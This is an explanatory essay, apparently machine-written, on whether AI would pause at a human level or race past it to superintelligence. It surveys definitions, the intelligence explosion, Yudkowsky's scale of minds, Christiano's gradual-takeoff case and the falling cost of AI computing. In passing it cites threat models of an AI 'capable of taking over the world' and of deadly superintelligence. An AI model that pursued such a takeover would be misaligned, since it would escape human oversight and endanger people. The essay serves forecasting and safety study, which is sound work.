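# Whether artificial general intelligence would pass through a human-level stage or quickly exceed it

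## What it would mean to skip the human level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Writers on AI disagree about how long takeoff would last, and some doubt that it would include a recognisable human-level stage.

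### Where the bars sit

Each of these definitions depends on where the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence are set. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks but sets superintelligence very high. A superintelligent system must reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. (The experts get only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence themselves.) *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires less, only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. A system could meet Bostrom's definition years before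 DeepMind's, so two people could agree about every event and still report takeoffs of different lengths.

The lower threshold also depends on how it is defined. AI Impacts (2014, since updated), a research group on the future of AI, has a page on the meanings of "human-level AI". In its 2016 and 2022 expert surveys, the group asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much more than AGI requires. The group also distinguishes a machine that matches a person at any price, say ten billion dollars a year, from one that does so for a human wage. The expensive machine could plausibly come years earlier. The 2026 announcements that AGI has arrived depend on such choices of definition.

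The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person, and a lot of it lies above the typical person. In chess, the range runs from someone who has just learned the moves to the world champion, and a system that played as well as a typical adult would still have most of the range above it.

Superintelligence, for its part, could take more than one form. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, distinguishes three:

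- Speed superintelligence is a mind like ours but faster. An example would be a digital copy of a human brain on a very fast computer, for which the outside world would seem to crawl.
- Collective superintelligence is many minds working together. A million copies of one AI programmer, each writing a different part of a huge program, would be a case.
- Quality superintelligence is a mind that thinks better. It would stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals, and could do intellectual work that no person could do in practice, however long they had.

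The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The example shows the difference between serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another, and throughput, which is the total work it does per second, including work done in parallel. A collective can rely on throughput if the job can be split into parts. Bostrom also thinks each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could, for instance, work out how to build a better one. If so, the distinction matters most early on, the period in dispute here.

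### Three readings of "skip"

The claim that AI will skip the human level can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

On the jagged reading, no system is ever near the human level in everything at once. Its abilities form what is usually called a jagged profile, far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argues that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many will be long past the human level by the time the slowest reaches it. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been far better than any person at arithmetic. Grace objects that the phrase suggests a machine competing with people on an even footing, when such a machine would strike us as extremely superhuman. Genewein and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from current models, which already exceed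 people in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI. They conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

How superhuman the first AGI would be depends on the definition, though. Grace has in mind a machine at least as good as a person at every skill. If AGI needs to match a typical person only on most tasks, a system can qualify while it is still poor at some. AI Impacts considered one such looser standard, "competitive with a human", but thought it hard to define meaningfully. If the measure is what companies will pay, some machines already exceed a worker, and a microscope might count as superhuman.

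On the brief-stay reading, AI passes through a human level but doesn't stay there long. This requires some overall measure of ability. Genewein and colleagues use a score that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed earlier. An agent's score is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all computable tasks, where V is how well the agent does on a task and K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to intuition. But it does make it meaningful to talk about a continuum of ability with a human range somewhere on it, even for a system with uneven abilities. The question is then how long the best AI stays in that range, and a big enough jump from one model to the next could skip it altogether.

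On the head-start reading, an AI reasons about as well as a person but is faster, more numerous and better at remembering from its first day. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of being digital. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and pause and restart them at will. Copies can also pool their experience far more quickly than people can by talking. None of this makes any single step of reasoning better than a person's, but such a system could still get far more done in a week than a person could.

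A system can fit one of these readings but not another. AI assistants might write and calculate better than any living person but be unable to retain what they learned last month. If that weakness took thirty years to fix, they would be worth about as much overall as a capable colleague until then. They would fit the jagged reading but not the brief-stay reading. Neuroscientists might instead scan a brain and run the copy at ten times human speed. The copy would have a head start over every living person, but it would have the same mix of talents as the person scanned. If nobody found a way to improve it, the quality of its thought could stay at the human level for fifty years.

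A human-level machine could also start without an advantage in speed or in numbers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind on hardware less powerful than a brain, an artificial being "who was literally slow". A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year would have no advantage in numbers, since hardly anyone could afford a second. Either machine could still stay at the human level only briefly if faster or cheaper computers arrived the year after.

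So evidence for one reading does not by itself support the others. If AI went from novice to champion at some game within a year, that would be evidence for the brief-stay reading, but only for that game. It would not show how fast the system was or what else it could do.

### From Turing to Humanville

Turing (1950) made the observation behind the head-start reading in the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. He noted that the parts of modern machines comparable to nerve cells "work about a thousand times faster". He treated the extra speed as a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed elsewhere, and concluded that engineers probably did not need to make the machines any faster. He thought the difficulty lay in the programming, which sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Turing hoped that machines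 would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but in this passage he considers the speed advantage only as a help in reaching human performance, and does not ask what would happen if machines needed only part of it to get there.

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had served as a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up.

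This argument starts from a machine that is already above the human range and gives no estimate of how long AI would take to get there from the level of an ordinary person. Good touched on that step in a less famous passage. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by ordinary reproduction. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. If that is right, no sensible buyer would settle for a human-level machine. However, the factor of two is a guess, and much of the argument depends on it.

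Good was also more careful about speed than some of his successors. He expected computers to reach pulse rates perhaps a million times higher than the brain's, but he noted that the brain does vastly more in parallel than any computer of the day. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be massively parallel too.

Bostrom argued in a 1998 paper that once there is human-level AI, there will soon be superintelligence, and gave several reasons. AIs would help to build better AIs. Funding would soar once the technology reached the human level, because each further improvement would be worth much more. One AI could acquire another's skills by copying them, without repeating the training. Faster hardware alone would also speed up AI. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, the same AI would think twice as fast after 18 months and about ten times as fast after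 five years. Bostrom called the result, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster, "weak superintelligence".

The hardware argument assumes that the gains come as serial speed. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors, and that processor speed and computing power per dollar might stop improving at the same rate. If processor speed lags, better hardware makes it easier to run more copies of a mind than to run one faster.

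The best-known image comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which compares human-level machine intelligence to a station on a railway line, with superhuman intelligence only a short distance beyond. Bostrom wrote that "the train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and would more likely "swoosh right by". The image combines two claims. The first is that AI progress would not end at the human level. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when AIs work in large groups. The second is that progress would not slow down at that point. The DeepMind group is much less sure of this, and allows for both acceleration and diminishing returns that slow progress.

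Most of the experts whose views Bostrom reported did not expect AI to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. In surveys, they estimated how long superintelligence would take once machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that it would come within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited AI researchers in the sample gave 5% and 50%. Bostrom thought a short gap was more likely than they did, and also warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable. Some researchers interviewed around the same time objected to the idea of a "human level" as ill-defined or misleading.

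### What divides the three positions

Today's disagreement is similar. Some people expect AI to go quickly from ordinary human ability to superintelligence because of machine speed, easy copying and AI's own work on AI. Others think that the human range is wide and that AI will take years or decades to cross it. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) considers how long AI would take to get from a normal human level to Einstein's, and finds that a common argument from brain size for "not long at all" does not work in any simple way. Still others deny that there is a single human level. They point out, as does the essay *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, that an AI may match human results with a quite different mix of skills, so it could, say, transform research while still being unable to do much that people do easily.

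They differ on several points of fact and judgement. People draw very different conclusions from the speed gap between circuits and neurons, and Good's caution about parallelism shows why the ratio of component speeds does not settle how fast a mind would run. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems do actual work, and that speed could be well below what the components suggest if each thought takes a great many steps. The width of the human range also matters. If the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is small compared with a year's progress in AI, AI will cross the range quickly even if it thinks slowly.

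Faster thinking may not bring equally fast progress, because even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human may have to wait for an experiment to finish. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing effects, AI's contribution to research and the growing effort that each further advance requires. They say the balance between them is hard to measure while the process is just beginning.

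Developers might also choose to stop. Bostrom doubted in 1998 that they would, because every step brings large economic payoffs, there is also a military motive, and there is no natural stopping point. But he thought strong political opposition could form once the question was about AI at or above the human level, since people might see superintelligence as a threat to their species' supremacy or survival.

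## The case for a quick passage

People who expect AI to go quickly from ordinary human ability to superintelligence mostly rely on three premises:

1. Nothing in physics or computing makes the human level a natural stopping point.
2. The gap between the least and the most able people is tiny beside the gap between a mouse and a person, so AI that improves steadily will cross it fast.
3. A machine that matches human reasoning keeps the advantages of being digital, so it is better than a person overall from the start.

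Few people dispute the first premise, but it doesn't establish how fast AI would improve. AI could improve without pause and still take a century to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's.

### No barrier at the human level

Human brains face limits that computers don't. Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, some of which concern size. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reproduces the list. The skull and the body's energy supply restrict how many neurons a person can have. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, so a much larger brain would be slow to coordinate its parts. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its parts can exchange signals at the speed of light.

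Human ability has no special place in theory either. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No computer can carry out the calculations AIXI requires, but engineers can build better and better approximations to it. People are somewhere below AIXI on the same scale, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes their level from any other.

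Chess programs didn't stop at the human level. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, lists the program Stockfish at a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2839. Under the Elo rating system, a gap of 706 points means Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half.

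Chess has fixed rules, though, and the wider world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be as much use. Sotala takes this objection seriously in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Forecasting further ahead often requires exponentially more measurements, as with the weather. Sotala replies that prediction can have limits without people being close to them. That seems right in general, but people may be close to them in particular fields. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters show real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Sotala explains that some fields give people too little feedback to learn from, which better data might partly fix. But if share prices are close to unpredictable for anyone, a superintelligent stockbroker might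 not do much better than a human one.

### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

The second premise comes from a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), which contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top, because other people are the only minds we deal with socially. Yudkowsky's scale has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans side by side and a long line continuing to the right.

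Yudkowsky judges the distance between minds by brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor. Yudkowsky adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. The introductory site AISafety.info makes a similar argument by analogy with physical size. People vary little in size compared with the range of things in the universe, and the same may be true of intelligence.

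The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be far off to the right. This astonished Yudkowsky, who had grown up on science fiction that put planet-sized computers at that end of the line, but he conceded that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. The speed of the crossing depends on how long the human stretch is compared with the part AI has already covered, and hardly at all on how far the line extends.

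The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with hypothetical dates on Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, then on the everyday view it might match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's view, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The calculation divides distance by speed. At a constant speed, if the step from chimp to person takes ten years and the step from person to Einstein takes one day, the first step is about 3,650 times as long as the second. If it were 100 times as long, the second step would take about five weeks, and if it were twice as long, five years. So the premise supports a quick passage only if the ratio is large and the distances measure the work that AI developers must do.

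Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that people's brains are nearly identical but doubts that we can infer much from this about how hard the crossing would be. The anatomy is also less one-sided than the drawing suggests. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimps. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains was therefore 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimp brain. Alexander says volume is only a rough guide to intelligence, but by this measure the drawing shouldn't place the two humans side by side.

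Recent progress in mathematics fits the premise better. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saw a turning point in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did extremely well in a demanding American school mathematics competition. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. AI went from the level of gifted teenagers to helping to solve a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians in less than two years. This is only one field, however, and most adults couldn't have solved the competition problems, so the two years cover only the upper part of the human range.

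### Thresholds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that smooth growth in what goes into AI could produce a sudden jump in what it can do. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which adding uranium bit by bit smoothly raises the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. At 0.99, a million neutrons shrink to about 43 after a thousand generations, while at 1.01 they grow to about 21 billion.

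Proponents of a quick passage think that modest changes in our ancestors' brains led to a large gain in ability. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimp brains but have the same main parts, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. The human brain evolved gradually, without any special module for engineering, yet only humans have been to the moon. If modest additions to the same basic design made such a difference in brains, they might do so in AI.

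Nobody knows what the decisive change was. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AI might need something else, such as better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AI. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. By their figures, which rely partly on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, so AI has had many chances to cross a threshold that depended only on a three- or fourfold increase in size. They allow that the decisive change in AI may take a new design and a decade of research.

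The effect of a threshold also depends on where it is. The one in human evolution came somewhere between apes and humans, so an AI that crossed a similar one might jump to the human level and then improve at an ordinary pace. To jump past the human level, an AI would have to make a bigger jump than our ancestors did or cross another threshold higher up. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their wider argument that superintelligence would be deadly doesn't depend on it. They use the possibility of thresholds to argue that people should act early.

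The idea of thresholds is in some tension with Yudkowsky's scale. If small differences between brains can have huge effects, then the similarity of Einstein's brain to other people's doesn't show that his abilities are close to theirs. Yudkowsky could reply that even if the difference in ability is large, the engineering distance is still small, so AI would cross it quickly.

### What a digital mind would keep

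On the head-start reading, an AI that reasons no better than a person still has other advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six in a table. Bostrom divides them somewhat differently and includes all but one, the ability to move between machines.

- Input and output speed. Nobody can read as fast as a language model or take in data from millions of sensors. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people benefit from their narrow channel, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world, which a machine might never need to learn. Models trained on human writing do seem able to use human ideas, but it isn't clear that this solves the problem.
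- Internal speed. However much money people have, they can't buy a faster brain. Developers can speed up an AI by running its successive steps faster or by doing more in parallel. Bostrom, who starts from how slowly neurons fire, thinks that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred successive steps. A machine could use methods that need millions.
- Memory. People can hold only four or five items in mind at a time. A machine with a larger working memory might see at a glance how hundreds of facts fit together, where a person has to work it out piece by piece. Bostrom also cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone. (He warns that it is misleading to compare a computer's memory chips directly with human working memory.)
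- Moving between machines. A person can't leave an ageing or tired brain for a better one. An AI could move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it was running, and different parts of it could run in different places.
- Exact copying. A physicist's child has to learn physics from the beginning. A copy of an AI physicist would know everything the original knew. Copies with the same goal would also avoid many of the disagreements that slow down human organisations.
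- Shared experience. A surgeon can describe an operation to colleagues but can't give them the skill. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that pool their data every hour, so that each knows what all the others have learned. Identical neural networks could even share the adjustments that learning makes to them.

Some of these advantages depend on the kind of AI. AIs can share memories directly only if they store them in a common format, so Bostrom doesn't expect the first digital copies of human brains to do this. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI may not learn to make good decisions just from records of what another AI did.

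Cost matters too, because nobody can run many copies of a machine that needs $1 billion worth of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion task would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. This assumes that recent trends continue, and more advanced AI might need much more computing.

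In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith takes this line of thought further than most. Computers were far better than people at memory and calculation long before they could hold a conversation. Smith argues that once AI gained most human abilities as well, the combination was superintelligence, even though people are still better at some things. His definition of superintelligence is much less demanding than the one used here.

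The digital advantages grow as computers improve, because a faster computer helps a program running on it more than it helps people. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would level off near the human level, at least when groups of AIs are counted. A single system might stop improving at about the level of a good scientist, but a million copies that share what they learn could become better than any human research institute. Genewein and colleagues expect AI's final level to depend on diminishing returns and limits to computing.

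Another objection is that AI may already be relying on some of these advantages when it reaches the human level. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes this objection to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. Before AI reasons as well as a person, developers can use speed, size and copying to make up for what it lacks. For example, a system might match a good programmer only because it tries a thousand solutions where the programmer tries one. Such a system would need further progress to get ahead, because it would already be using much of its advantage to keep up.

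### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, answers that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck. Something must let AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through years of further research, and Byrnes can't see what that would be for the kind of AI he expects. (He sets the bar for AGI high. His example is founding a company and taking it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.)

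In Byrnes's view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The plan for the whole brain has to fit into the human genome, yet this one design has produced farming, science and computers without modification. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple method of general learning exists, that today's language models don't have it, and that someone will eventually find it.

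Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. In Byrnes's view, this quickly teaches them much of what people know but gives them no clear way to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. Reaching the human level would be hard, but the same process would then carry it further with little extra work. Researchers could add neurons, run it faster and make copies of it.

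He thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He expects zero to thirty person-years of research, and zero to two calendar years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points within about a week. AI that improves AI could shorten this further, but he doesn't rely on it. In 2025 he guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

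A commenter under the essay disputes the jump, arguing that before anyone has an efficient version of the new method, someone will have a wasteful one that needs a large data centre, and developers will combine it with imitation to get useful results sooner. The commenter also estimates from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing. If a skilled system ran on one graphics card, a company could rent 300 of them the same day. If it already needed the largest data centre in the world, the next step could take years. The speed of the passage therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first working version is, which nobody can measure before it exists.

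Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), also by Alexander, takes a position between the two. Getting from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to ChatGPT took five years, most of them spent scaling up. Companies now have the computers to scale up a new method quickly. But Alexander expects them to switch only when language models stop improving, and thinks progress would most likely continue from that point at about the same rate.

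Byrnes is not the only researcher looking beyond language models. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, among the leading figures who think that scaling them up won't be enough. But this view became harder to believe after a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of a problem that might have a simple answer and still defeat everyone for a long time. The proof suggests that such models can go beyond what people already know, though it doesn't show that they can run a company for years without help.

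### What each premise needs

Theory supports the claim that nothing stops AI at the human level, but the claim also depends on an empirical question, which is how much room there is to outperform the best people in each field. There is plenty of room in chess, but there may be little in picking shares. AI can become superintelligent only if there is room in nearly all the fields that matter.

The claim about Yudkowsky's scale is almost entirely empirical. It requires that crossing the human range take little AI development work and that progress not slow down within that range. Both conditions can be tested against the history of AI on particular tasks. The claim also makes the conceptual assumption that minds can be ranked along a single line, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. The argument could rely on thresholds or Byrnes's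 undiscovered method instead of steady progress, but these are harder to test in advance.

Anyone who has the program can copy, pause or move an AI that runs on ordinary computers. How fast the first human-level AI would think and how many copies its owners could afford are empirical questions. The premise also requires that AI reach the human level without already relying on these digital advantages, so that they can still add to its abilities.

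## The case for a long crossing

Many people who expect AI to spend years within the range of human ability agree that superintelligence is possible. They dispute that the similarity among human brains implies AI will cross that range quickly. They expect the first human-level AI to be expensive and to follow a series of slightly worse ones.

### Broken machines

Yudkowsky's drawing puts Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains have nearly the same design. Grace points out that the cleverest people may have better specimens of the same design, with fewer things wrong with them.

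Grace's example is a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move, but water pumps illustrate the same point. Suppose a farmer owns fifty pumps of one model. The best lifts 100 litres a minute, and the worst lifts only 5 because its seal has cracked. A mechanic can bring the worst pump up to 100 in an afternoon. Now suppose an inventor who has never seen this model builds a pump from scratch, and it also lifts 5 litres a minute. The mechanic only had to restore a finished design, but the inventor still has to come up with one. That could take a week or a century, and the inventor can't tell which from how alike the farmer's pumps are.

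Harmful mutations may affect brains much as wear affects pumps. Suppose a new pump lifts 100 litres a minute and each worn part cuts the remaining output by a tenth. A pump with 7 worn parts then lifts about 48 litres a minute, and one with 22 lifts about 10. If a farmer replaces the weakest pumps every year, the spread in output settles where replacement keeps pace with wear. That spread would be the same whether the pump had taken one year to design or a hundred. In people, new mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so Grace would expect a range of ability however hard it was to design a better brain. She allows that we could learn something about AI from the human range if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

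Grace also gives the stranger example of dead people, whose brains can look much like those of the living. AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago, but didn't then move quickly through the range of living people's abilities. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter for ability.

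This removes one reason to think that the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. Grace says a firmer conclusion would require knowing more about why people differ in intelligence. She then turned to more direct evidence on how long AI takes to cross the range.

It is also unclear whether AI developers are more like the inventor or the mechanic. The reader also suggested that computers might quickly become better examples of a design that already works. Grace thought it would be strange for a field with so much effort behind it to have a good design but only broken examples of it. This objection seems right about faults but weaker about size, because developers can build a larger version of a working design, which nobody can do with a brain.

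### A worse version first

Christiano made the best-known positive case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". His basic claim is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay in an exchange that opens with Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage objections.

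Christiano expects this because so many people would profit from the worse version. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and made enormous profits for six months. He likewise expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is great at it.

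Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years. A "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay critical of Christiano's argument, calls it much faster than any mainstream view predicts. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though mostly for cases close to the boundary.

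The history of technology mostly supports a long crossing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, in any technology, on measures that people cared about.

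Yudkowsky replies that a worse version may exist and still not matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. He also doubts that having most of the ideas behind a technology brings even a tenth of the results, since nobody ran a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. And a useful AI might make little difference to the economy if the obstacles are legal, as even perfect machine translation wouldn't abolish trade barriers.

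So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Genewein and colleagues list work that models short of AGI have already done, though at high cost, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Imperfect AI is clearly useful, but world output hasn't doubled in four years, so Christiano's own test remains undecided, and a later discovery could break the pattern.

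Progress can also be continuous and still fast. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his prediction as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. For work on AI itself, Davidson gives roughly a 10% chance that the same transition takes less than a year, 30% that it takes less than three, and 70% that it takes less than ten, which leaves about a 30% chance of a decade or more. However, these estimates start from the point when AI can do only a fifth of the work, so the time spent at the human level could be much shorter.

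### Apes and people

Human evolution is the example behind the idea of thresholds and the hardest case for Christiano's argument. If a small change in brain design once made an enormous difference, a slightly worse AI might be worth very little.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for spaceflight or science. A kennel that bred dogs only for coat colour might get a much faster dog by accident, while one that bred for speed would probably get there in small steps. AI developers are selecting for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow more smoothly. AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution selected for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and that it isn't clear humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. The group adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways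 of sharing knowledge. If so, the gap between chimps and humans shows how much a group gains from pooling its knowledge, but is much weaker evidence of what a small improvement to a single mind can do.

Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals proved capable of nuclear engineering, and getting from apes to people took only a limited number of new genes. He concludes that at least one small change in design has had very wide effects, and that AI developers might come across another. He accuses Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the main exception.

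Christiano's second answer is that if general ability is so valuable, developers will try to get it as early as possible, even if the machine is slow or expensive. The first general AI would then be weaker than a person. In their exchange, Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true", but he doesn't see why such a system would need five more years to get anywhere interesting once someone gave it 100 times as much computing power. He adds that it might also have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code.

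Christiano's first answer shows that the fossil record alone is not enough to infer a jump in AI, but it doesn't rule one out. Whether a jump happens then depends largely on whether anyone could supply the extra computing power soon after the first general system appeared.

### What the first one would cost

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect the first human-level system to be expensive. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres per second. Gunmakers who could manage only 100 metres per second would pass 500 as soon as they could, even if the new gun cost almost a hundred times as much as the old one. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump too.

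If human-quality AI is valuable enough, someone will build it while it is still very expensive to run. The group also expects developers to be using enormous amounts of hardware by then, since they would be unlikely to leave such an easy improvement until last, so another hundredfold increase might not be available. Easy copying does not produce a jump by itself either. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

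Recent prices partly fit this picture. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks (standard tests of AI) had required more expensive models, but that the price of reaching any given score fell five- to tenfold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, found an even faster fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

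At that rate, the expensive phase would be short. Suppose a year's work by the first human-level AI costs $1 billion, and a comparable person costs $100,000. The AI then costs 10,000 times as much, and the two would cost the same after about 3.6 years (log(10,000) ÷ log(13)). A company spending $1 billion a year could run one copy at first, 13 after a year, 169 after two and 2,197 after three. The table shows the wait for other starting prices, and for a fourfold annual fall, the more cautious rate that Genewein and colleagues use for computing costs.

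| First cost of a year's work | Years to reach $100,000 at 13-fold a year | Years at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| $100 million | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| $1 billion | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| $10 billion | 4.5 | 8.3 |

The 13-fold rate may be too high for this purpose because it measures prices, which also fall when AI companies compete harder. Genewein and colleagues get their fourfold rate by combining hardware that improves about 1.5-fold a year with programs that become about three times as efficient.

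The fall in price also seems to slow down. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news article on the Epoch research, it began at 66% a quarter and was down to 32% a quarter after two years, which is a little under fivefold a year. On some tests the price barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The rate also varies widely around the average. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price of a 75% score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on exam questions also may not match it in a job.

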